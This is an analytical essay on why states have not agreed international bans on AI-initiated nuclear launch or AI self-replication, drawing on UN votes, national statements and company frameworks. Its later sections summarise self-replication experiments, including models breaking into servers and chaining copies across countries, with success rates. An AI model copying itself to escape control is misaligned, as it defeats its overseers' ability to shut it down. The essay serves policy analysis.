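# Low-cost AI prohibitions that states did not agree, and what they show about the race explanation

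## Two AI bans that look cheap, and the explanation they test

An AI red line is a rule that forbids some use or behaviour of artificial intelligence outright, whatever benefits it might bring. Most AI regulation is less strict. A law may require a company to test a system or publish facts about it, and then let the company go ahead. Campaigners and many scientists want governments to write a few red lines into international agreements because the harms they fear would cross borders.

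Two of the proposals stand out because states would seem to give up almost nothing by accepting them. One would forbid letting AI start a nuclear launch, and the other would forbid AI systems from copying themselves onto other computers without human permission. As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement contains either ban.

Officials and commentators usually explain the shortage of AI agreements by rivalry, above all between the United States and China. Neither country wants to fall behind, so neither will restrict itself. Rivalry is a good explanation for refusing to slow down AI development, but a less obvious one for refusing to give up something that neither country wants to do. The two bans would require little sacrifice, so they are a useful test of the explanation.

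### The Global Call

The most prominent request for such rules is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. By mid-2026, more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations had signed it. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Several are from China, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the AI company Z.ai. The organisers invited individuals and organisations to sign, not governments, so the list is evidence about expert opinion and doesn't commit any state.

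The text urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, but does not specify the red lines. The organisers offer examples, which they sort into limits on how people use AI, such as a ban on using it to launch nuclear weapons, and limits on what AI systems do, such as a ban on replicating themselves. They leave the choice of red lines and the exact wording to scientists and diplomats.

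The deadline is less demanding than it sounds, because the organisers' plan leaves a finished treaty for later. The year would end with either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing ministers opening treaty talks. Even so, progress is well behind that plan. On 24 November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that two months earlier the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, but not for any prohibition.

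The missed deadline proves little by itself, since the campaign chose the date and treaties often take years. But we still need to explain why even the items on the list that would require states to give up the least have not become binding.

### The race explanation and its two versions

President Trump gave a short version of the race explanation in September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but did not want the country to "lose our edge in the global competition on this with China". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports both remarks. Both men were talking about the speed of the whole industry, not an international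 ban on a particular use of AI, so their remarks alone don't explain a refusal of red lines.

Outside government, Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, explains the reasoning. If American companies slow down and China does not, Washington may lose its advantage in what could be the most important technology of the century. Beijing faces the same problem in reverse. Restraint is therefore rational for a state only if it is confident enough that its rival will also hold back. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, adds that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

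All of this belongs to the cost version of the race explanation, in which states refuse a ban because keeping it would slow them relative to a rival. If this is right, states should agree more easily to bans that would slow them less, and they should have no reason of this kind to resist a ban that would not slow them at all.

The distrust version is broader and holds that rivalry makes states refuse a ban even when they would lose nothing by keeping it. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, gives an example of this distrust. The Chinese experts in it conclude that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to both want to contain China. They were discussing a general slowdown, which could disadvantage China, but a government that reads safety proposals this way may well be suspicious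 even of one that would require it to give up little.

The two versions are easy to confuse because both involve worries about cheating. If a state keeps a ban on training AI models above a certain size while its rival cheats, it falls behind, so it has good reason to refuse the ban unless it can check compliance. Distrust matters in this case because complying means giving up something valuable. But if the ban covers something the state would never do anyway, a cheating rival leaves it no worse off for having signed, since the rival would have done the same thing without an agreement. (Signing could leave the state worse off if it then relaxed its guard, but it can avoid that.) Ordinary fear of cheating therefore gives little reason to refuse such a ban. To explain a refusal, the distrust version needs a further motive, such as a suspicion that the proposal is a trap or a dislike of letting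 the rival's inspectors in.

### What makes a ban cheap

A low-cost prohibition is a ban on something a state does not plan to do and would gain little by doing, so that keeping it gives up almost no advantage. Three questions settle whether a given ban qualifies:

1. Does the state plan to do the thing?
2. Would it gain by doing it?
3. Would keeping the ban limit anything else it wants?

The second question is there because plans change. A government with no intention of doing something today may still want the option in a crisis, and giving up that option is a loss if the thing would be useful then. Supporters of red lines tend to overlook the third question. A ban's wording and the inspections that enforce it may cover more than the act everyone condemns, so a ban can do well on the first two questions and still be burdensome.

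The answers can also differ from state to state, and any binding promise takes away some freedom of action. The claim is that the leading AI powers would give up almost nothing by accepting these two bans.

### AI and nuclear launch

The nuclear ban concerns one point in a much larger system. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the collection of people, sensors, networks and procedures that a state uses to warn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the American version, which by some estimates consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Radars and infrared satellites look for missile launches. A warning system combines data from these two independent sources, which work by different physical principles, and reports to the president and military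 leaders whether an attack is under way. They then confer, and if the president orders a strike, the network carries the order to bombers, submarines and missile silos. It has to be able to do so during and after an attack on the United States.

AI could be used at any of these points. The ban would apply to the decision to launch, and the United States seems to have no plan to use AI there that it would have to give up. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress later declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action.

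The gain from automatic launch also looks small. A leader would give up the decision to launch nuclear weapons to save a few minutes at best. Those minutes might be worth more to a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack, so the gain may differ among the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea).

A ban that covers only the launch decision would still let armed forces use AI in the rest of NC3, as they want to do. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, said that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* quotes another American general who would like AI to find the fastest and most secure route for sending an order to the forces.

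But states would give up little under this ban partly because it is narrow. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* identifies a harder problem elsewhere in the system, where AI may give leaders false confidence in their information. A rule that dealt with that problem would restrict things the armed forces want. The *Global Call* already moves a little in this direction, since its example covers "critical command-and-control decisions" as well as the authority to launch.

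A senior US official has said that the race is irrelevant to the narrow ban. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. In the same interview he insisted that American companies must keep their lead over China. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying of the need for a human in major operations, "there's nothing to do with competition".

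### AI that copies itself

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, together with the software that runs it. Companies routinely copy these files to serve customers from many data centres. In self-replication, an AI system instead makes a working copy of itself on other computers without human approval. The system would have to obtain its own file, gain access to suitable machines and get the copy running there. Anyone who then wanted to switch it off would first have to find all the copies.

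A government seems to have little reason to plan for a model to copy itself without human approval, since it can order more copies if it wants them. An unapproved copy is a powerful tool that its owner no longer controls, and a rival might obtain it. Wagman, who considers the race a serious obstacle to slowing AI down, includes replication on a short list of dangers that benefit neither Washington nor Beijing. The ban also doesn't seem to interfere with anything else, because copying with human approval stays legal.

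How much states would give up under this ban also depends on its wording. A narrow ban on unapproved copying seems to require little of them, but the *Global Call* gives the example of a ban on developing systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The skills that make a system useful for writing software and operating computers may also let it copy itself, so banning the capability could rule out products that companies want to sell. The clause on self-improvement bears even more directly on the race, because AI is already speeding up AI development.

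Even the narrow ban on self-replication would require more of a state than the nuclear ban does. A state can comply with the nuclear ban by leaving its own launch procedures as they are. To comply with a ban on self-replication, it would have to ensure that systems built by private companies never replicate themselves without being told to, which requires safeguards and supervision. These cost money, but it is less clear whether they would put a state at a disadvantage against its rival, especially if the rival has to pay for them too.

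### How firmly a state can commit itself

States can support a ban in ways that differ greatly in strength. From weakest to strongest, the steps are:

1. A national policy. One government says what it will do, and a later government can change it. The American promise to keep a human in the loop is of this kind.
2. A joint statement. Two or more governments say the same thing together, as the United States and China did in November 2024 about human control over the use of nuclear weapons.
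3. A political declaration. A group of governments adopts a fuller set of commitments, often one that others can join later. It creates no legal duty.
4. A General Assembly resolution. UN members vote on a text that recommends and does not oblige, and the count shows who objects. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5. The United States voted against it after supporting a similar one in 2024, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.
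5. A treaty. The states that join take on obligations under international law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 is an example, from the middle of the Cold War.
6. A treaty with verification, under which the parties can check on one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 set up a body that has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

This list leaves out hotlines and regular talks because they prohibit nothing. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival. They would not change the balance of AI power between the two countries, and neither side can enforce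 them.

"No agreement" can mean that states never endorsed a ban together, or that they endorsed it only in a non-binding form. Washington and Beijing have endorsed the nuclear ban in a joint statement, but not in a treaty. For the self-replication ban, the *Global Call* can cite only a consensus among scientists, who cannot commit a state. The main evidence of that consensus is a statement that Chinese and Western experts issued in Beijing in 2024.

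Under the cost version of the race explanation, states should find both bans easy to agree on if keeping them would mean giving up almost nothing. Why, then, did states not agree to them?

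## What states have accepted and refused on AI and nuclear launch

The United States, Britain and France have jointly promised to keep humans in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China has made a similar promise with the United States. These promises are voluntary. When the UN General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution demanding human control, none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it. The wording matters because some of the texts cover only the launch decision, while others cover far more of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

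### The promises of 2022 to 2024

The United States, the United Kingdom and France made their pledge in 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The 1970 treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. The three governments repeated the pledge in October 2025, with Donald Trump back in office, in a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025). They are committed to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons.

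The pledge goes well beyond the launch decision. A missile warning helps inform a president's choice, and the message that carries the order to a submarine helps execute it. Still, the pledge is only national policy, and each government judges for itself which actions are critical.

In September 2024 about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul. The text announced there was not legally binding and called for human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. The blueprint covered military AI in general, so China's decision doesn't show that it objected to the nuclear clause.

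Two months later, China accepted a narrower statement. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes these words and urges other states to make similar declarations.

Of the texts that nuclear-armed states have accepted, the Biden-Xi statement comes closest to the narrow ban. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and leaves both countries free to use AI in warning, planning and communications. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and their rivalry did not stop them from endorsing the ban in principle. But they did not define human control or say how either side could check the other's compliance, and the statement creates no legal duty.

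### What resolution 80/23 asks for

In July 2025, Mexico began consulting other governments on a draft General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear launch. None of the resolution's sponsors has nuclear weapons. When Mexico presented the text to the First Committee on 30 October, it told other governments that the resolution would set up no new process and need no money (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

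The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/23. Its operative part, which follows a long preamble, has four paragraphs:

1. The Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish national policies on NC3 systems that contain AI. The policies should affirm that humans will keep control and oversight of these systems, and that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks these states to tell relevant forums how they are carrying this out, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.
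3. It stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should work out in existing disarmament bodies and at meetings of treaty members, such as those of the NPT.
4. It places the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session.

Paragraph 1 covers all NC3 systems, with or without AI. The narrow ban appears only in paragraph 2, in the same sentence as a wider promise.

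It is hard to say how much paragraph 1 would restrict a nuclear-armed state, because the Assembly did not define human control or oversight. Armed forces presumably comply already if oversight means only that officers supervise each system. But if a person has to approve each step, paragraph 1 could rule out uses of AI that they want, such as picking the fastest surviving route for an order. A government could therefore reasonably dislike paragraph 1 even if it did not want to automate a launch.

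The sponsors had a reason to reach beyond the launch decision, since the person who makes it may be acting on bad information from a machine, and a ban on automatic launch would not prevent that. In a January 2026 analysis for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani write that developers have little data on which to train or test AI for nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in real use. They add that an adversary could tamper with the training data so that the system ignores certain threats, and that officers under pressure may trust its advice too much because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

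Resolution 80/23 is not legally binding, although it uses the word "demands". If every nuclear-weapon state complied fully with paragraph 2, the result would be a set of published national policies, the weakest form of commitment. The preamble takes note of the French and British pledge, and the United States, Britain and France could fairly say that they had already published most of what paragraph 2 calls for.

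### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Klare dates the vote to 6 November, but the UN's own record is more reliable.

On 1 December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The remaining nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. Britain and France did not oppose the separate resolution on military AI that the Assembly adopted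 the same day, so their objection seems specific to the nuclear text.

In committee, states also voted separately on two paragraphs of the draft. One, in the preamble, links technical weaknesses of AI, such as malfunctions, intrusion by outsiders and hallucinations, to the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The other, paragraph 4, is on the 2026 agenda.

| Nuclear-armed states | Technical weaknesses of AI | 2026 agenda | Whole draft |
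|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, Israel, Russia, United States | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| China, India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained |

Five nuclear-armed states voted against paragraph 4, on discussing the subject again in 2026, even though such a discussion would not have restricted anyone's use of AI. The United States may have had an unrelated reason, because it was asking the sponsors of yearly nuclear resolutions to introduce them only every two or three years.

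The committee held no separate vote on paragraph 1 or paragraph 2, so the 118-9-44 result doesn't show how any nuclear-armed state would have voted on a resolution that dealt only with AI starting a nuclear launch. But a government that wanted to support the ban on automatic launch and reject the rest could have requested a separate vote on paragraph 2. Even that vote would have been an imperfect test, because the ban was part of a longer sentence.

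Most of the other states that abstained in committee were European, and many, including Canada, Japan and South Korea, were American allies. Australia, also an ally, voted for the resolution. Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the draft as a whole but voted to bring the subject back in 2026.

### The reasons they gave

France explained the Western votes on 31 October on behalf of all three governments. It said they had been unable to support the resolution because the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of using AI. In the next sentence, they reiterated their "long-standing commitment to maintain human control and involvement" in critical actions concerning nuclear use.

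The two sentences are consistent, because a government can intend to keep humans in control and still object to a text that treats AI mainly as a danger. The preamble mentions benefits only for nuclear disarmament, where AI might help with tasks such as verification. It does not cover whether AI could improve early warning or give leaders better information in a crisis.

But a lack of balance doesn't fully explain a vote against. Japan had a similar complaint and abstained, after praising Mexico for its revisions. Switzerland also thought the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but voted in favour. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records both explanations. France, Britain and the United States must either have given the point more weight or had other objections they did not state.

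The three governments allude to rivalry with China in their statement, but not in connection with AI. They criticise an unnamed nuclear-weapon state for a "significant and opaque" build-up of its arsenal. Three days later the American delegate made the same complaint about China by name, and told the committee that the obstacle to disarmament was China and Russia's failure to engage in serious arms control. Their statement's paragraph on AI does not mention a rival or suggest that human control would put anyone at a disadvantage. This is only modest evidence against the race explanation, since diplomats do not have to give their real reasons.

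Unlike the Western three, Russia did not promise human control when it explained its vote on 30 October. It argued that states should not separate AI in nuclear systems from strategic stability, meaning a balance in which no nuclear power is tempted to strike first. It also said the discussion should take place mainly among nuclear-armed states. Russia called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, and any commitment would be open to conflicting interpretations.

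Russia's objection about definitions has some merit, and states that did not vote with it raised similar concerns. India said there was no common understanding of some of the concepts. Switzerland regretted that the text did not address the particular problems of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. Yet the United States and China had used the phrase in 2024 without a definition. The vagueness may have made that statement easier to accept, since neither side had to change anything it was doing.

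Of the states that did not vote for the resolution, India came closest to endorsing the narrow ban. Its delegate told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. The delegate said India abstained because AI in NC3 was a complex subject that needed more discussion, AI might improve these systems, and states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

The evidence on Pakistan and China is second-hand. According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan objected that the resolution missed nuclear risks from AI outside NC3 and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run their command systems and how much they disclose about them. The first objection fits Pakistan's vote for the paragraph on AI's technical weaknesses, which no other nuclear-armed state supported. On China, Mennesson and Harjani report only that its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear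 powers. This is too vague to support much, which is unfortunate because China's reasons matter more than most for testing the race explanation.

North Korea and Israel both took the floor to explain votes on other nuclear resolutions, without mentioning this one in those speeches.

None of the nuclear-armed states that explained their positions defended letting AI decide to launch. Their stated objections were to the rest of the text, or to where and when the discussion took place. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and India) have publicly committed to having humans decide on nuclear use, counting the Biden-Xi statement.

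Some supporters saw the narrow ban as the most important part of the resolution. Zimbabwe's delegate said that computer systems and AI should never be in a position to make decisions about launching nuclear weapons, and Iran's said that states must never delegate nuclear decisions to autonomous systems. Egypt, which also voted in favour, complained that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in search of agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had rejected the result anyway. Even if Egypt is right that the concessions won none of them over, this doesn't show that a resolution confined to launch would have failed, because the text kept the broad demand in paragraph 1.

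*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Of these, the nuclear divide is easiest to see in the votes. The United States and Russia voted the same way, as did India and Pakistan. Rivals may refuse the same text because each distrusts the other. But all nine states that withheld support have nuclear weapons, and they include Britain, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which are not contenders for first place in AI.

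### What happened in 2026

At the February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 attending states signed the declaration, but the United States and China did not. China had not endorsed the text from the earlier Seoul summit either, but the United States had. Like the Seoul text, the declaration covered military AI as a whole, so not signing it did not amount to rejecting human control of nuclear weapons.

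The United States and China continued to deal directly with each other on AI, first through the dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 and then at the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen in November. But no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks includes the agreement on human involvement that Treasury Secretary Bessent reported.

Even taken at face value, Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement but also weaker. It covers every kind of major military action, but it requires only that a person be involved in the decision, not that they control it. An officer who watches a system choose a target and has no power to stop it is involved in some sense. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear launch specifically, and both governments put the words on record. The 2024 statement therefore remains the clearer commitment on nuclear launch, although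 the US presidency has since changed hands.

Wider UN negotiations on autonomous weapons also produced no prohibition. They ended in November with a plan for further talks, after Russian opposition weakened the outcome, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

On 4 December 2026, the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended a conference at the UN with an appeal to keep nuclear weapons under human control because of the risks from AI. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reports that 75 countries backed the appeal. The treaty bans nuclear weapons outright for its members, and none of the 75 has any, so the appeal required nothing of them. The nuclear powers did not attend.

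## What governments and companies have said on AI self-replication

States have voted on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but no government appears to have proposed a ban on AI self-replication in an international negotiation. Scientists proposed such a ban in 2024. Since then, governments and companies have treated self-replication as a danger to test for or monitor, when they have mentioned it at all.

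### The Beijing statement of 2024

The best-known version of the ban comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. In Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the group proposed five red lines in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, on replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. Under the first, an AI system must never "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

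The newsletter AI Safety in China counts 24 signatories to IDAIS's Beijing statement. Those from China included the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research. Those from North America included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Nobody from a leading American AI company is on IDAIS's list of signatories, although Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the group's next statement.

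The wording covers more than unapproved copying. Because it includes the word "able", a system could break the rule by having the ability to copy itself, even if it never did so. A system that copied itself with permission but without human help would also break the rule, which requires both approval and assistance. The *Global Call* is looser on this point because its example requires only human authorisation.

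The clause on new AI systems covers another kind of replication. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways for a language model to reproduce, including copying and altering its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and teaching a new model from samples of its own output. Small models replicated and evolved, but Hintze judges that teaching is not yet a feasible way for a large model to reproduce. For the most capable systems, the more immediate concern is that the model's file will be copied.

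The signatories also wanted the red lines enforced, which would require much more of states than the prohibition itself. Governments would register powerful models and large training runs, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules.

On the second day of the meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. This may be the closest the proposal has come to a government that could act on it. But this account is the organisers' own summary of a private conversation, and China did not later propose the ban to other states.

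### What the experts asked for next

In its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued at Venice in September 2024, IDAIS said that developers should demonstrate to their own national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, it called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The *Global Call* followed two months later. Many of its signatories, including senior Chinese scientists, had also signed the earlier statement, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

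The next IDAIS declaration, which Yao, Bengio and others signed in London in 2026, shifted its emphasis to AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. It mentions loss of control as a challenge still ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

The organisers of the *Global Call* changed their priority as well. In September 2026 they joined another group in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. The statement asks governments to limit this until it can be done safely, and doesn't mention self-replication. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also singled out recursive self-improvement in its list of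 what every country should do at once.

The Beijing statement put AI self-copying and self-improvement in a single red line. By 2026 campaigners were pressing for a ban on self-improvement and saying little about self-copying, even though the leading AI powers would have to give up far more under the first ban and apparently little under the second. The campaigners may be right that self-improvement is the greater danger. But the change shows that people won't necessarily push for a ban just because states would lose little by agreeing to it.

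### A ban never tabled and a ban refused

There seems to be no draft resolution on AI self-replication, and no vote or explanation of a vote, so states cannot be said to have refused a ban. By contrast, Mexico drafted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, the nuclear-armed states voted on it, and several of them explained their votes. A delegation may have raised the idea of a self-replication ban in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but governments use that forum for discussion, not treaty negotiation.

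The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 is the closest thing to an intergovernmental position. Twenty-seven countries, including the United States but not China, adopted it with the European Union. They recognised that AI might pose severe risks if it could evade human oversight, including by replicating without human approval. They agreed to work on risk thresholds and safeguards but did not propose a prohibition.

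Even people looking for narrow agreements have chosen subjects other than self-replication. Speaking to the UN Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In November, Guterres told the Council that humans alone must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. For the most advanced AI models, besides the global risk framework, he asked only for common baselines and shared ways to evaluate risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

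The missing nuclear treaty and the missing self-replication treaty are therefore different kinds of evidence. The nuclear-armed states declined to support an existing text, so the question is which part they disliked and why. For self-replication, we need to explain why no government wrote a text.

Rivalry could also explain governments' silence. A government that expects Washington or Beijing to refuse may not bother to draft anything. In September 2026, President Trump gave governments reason to expect a US refusal when he told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any global arrangement for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But a government might also stay silent because it thinks companies already have good reason to prevent unapproved copying, doesn't know how to define the offence,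 or cares more about other dangers. The silence is about equally consistent with all of these explanations.

The evidence for rivalry would be stronger if sponsors had dropped a draft after American or Chinese objections, or if an official had admitted to holding one back for that reason. No such case seems to have come to light. It would be just as wrong to assume that states would have accepted the ban if someone had proposed it.

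### What exists instead

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. This is a conditional prohibition, but each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments do not mention self-replication.

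Two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, did name self-replication in their own safety frameworks, but later gave it less weight. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes. Anthropic originally made autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards. In 2024 it reduced replication to a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from the ASL-3 capability thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from a category of risks that could hold up a release to a category that it only researches.

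A model that can copy itself onto one badly protected server is much less dangerous than one that can also find money, avoid detection and keep its copies running for months, so a company might sensibly set its threshold at the second kind of model. Still, neither framework contains an outright ban that governments could copy into a treaty.

The European Union goes a little further in law. The preamble to its AI Act lists models making copies of themselves among the risks that general-purpose AI may pose. The Act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess and manage the risk of losing control of a model. Self-replication is among the capabilities they should consider, but they set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Act bans some other practices outright, such as social scoring, so the EU could have added self-replication to an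 existing list of prohibitions.

China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to take control from humans. The framework is guidance and does not prohibit self-replication.

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, test for a similar risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, including its weights, code and running environment, on other machines without human supervision. The researchers assign agents to keep a service running as demand rises and falls, and check whether they replicate. In a newer scenario, an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service. The test has thresholds, but it does not bind anyone outside the laboratory.

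### What the tests show

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, published the first widely noticed result on AI self-replication in December 2024. They instructed a model from Meta and one from Alibaba to replicate themselves. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The team declared in the paper's title that frontier AI had crossed the self-replicating red line. In a 2025 study, the same group reported 70% success for a smaller Alibaba model. But Air and colleagues point out that this model had direct access to the target, so it did not have to break in.

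Shanghai AI Laboratory reached a different conclusion in July 2025. It placed most of the models it tested in a "green" zone for self-replication and certain reasoning models in a "yellow" one, and found that none had crossed its red line. The two Shanghai groups could disagree because each had chosen its own test and red line. Negotiators would also have to choose a test and decide where to draw the line.

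In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the parts of AI self-replication separately. Its RepliBench tests, by Black and colleagues, covered obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, where the score measures how often at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The institute did not test whether a model could carry out the whole sequence.

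In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research asked each model to carry out the whole sequence of breaking into a second computer and setting up a working AI model there. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests. The table gives results for most of the models they tested. Some models refused the task in many runs, and the success rates exclude those runs.

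| Model | Whose weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Another model's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
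| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. Alibaba publishes their weights, so the researchers could give the models access to them. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, so the Claude and GPT models installed a copy of Qwen instead. These results show that the Claude and GPT models have the skills to copy a model, but a closed model would first have to obtain its own weights to replicate itself.

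The team also tried a chain of copies. It gave one instruction to a Qwen model on a machine in Canada and then left it alone. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. The researchers stopped the chain there, after 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The test conditions were easy. Each target had a single, fairly simple weakness and no further defences, and the researchers supplied machines with the costly chips that such models need. They also told the models to replicate. Success under these conditions is evidence that the models are capable of replicating, but it is little evidence of whether they would try without being asked.

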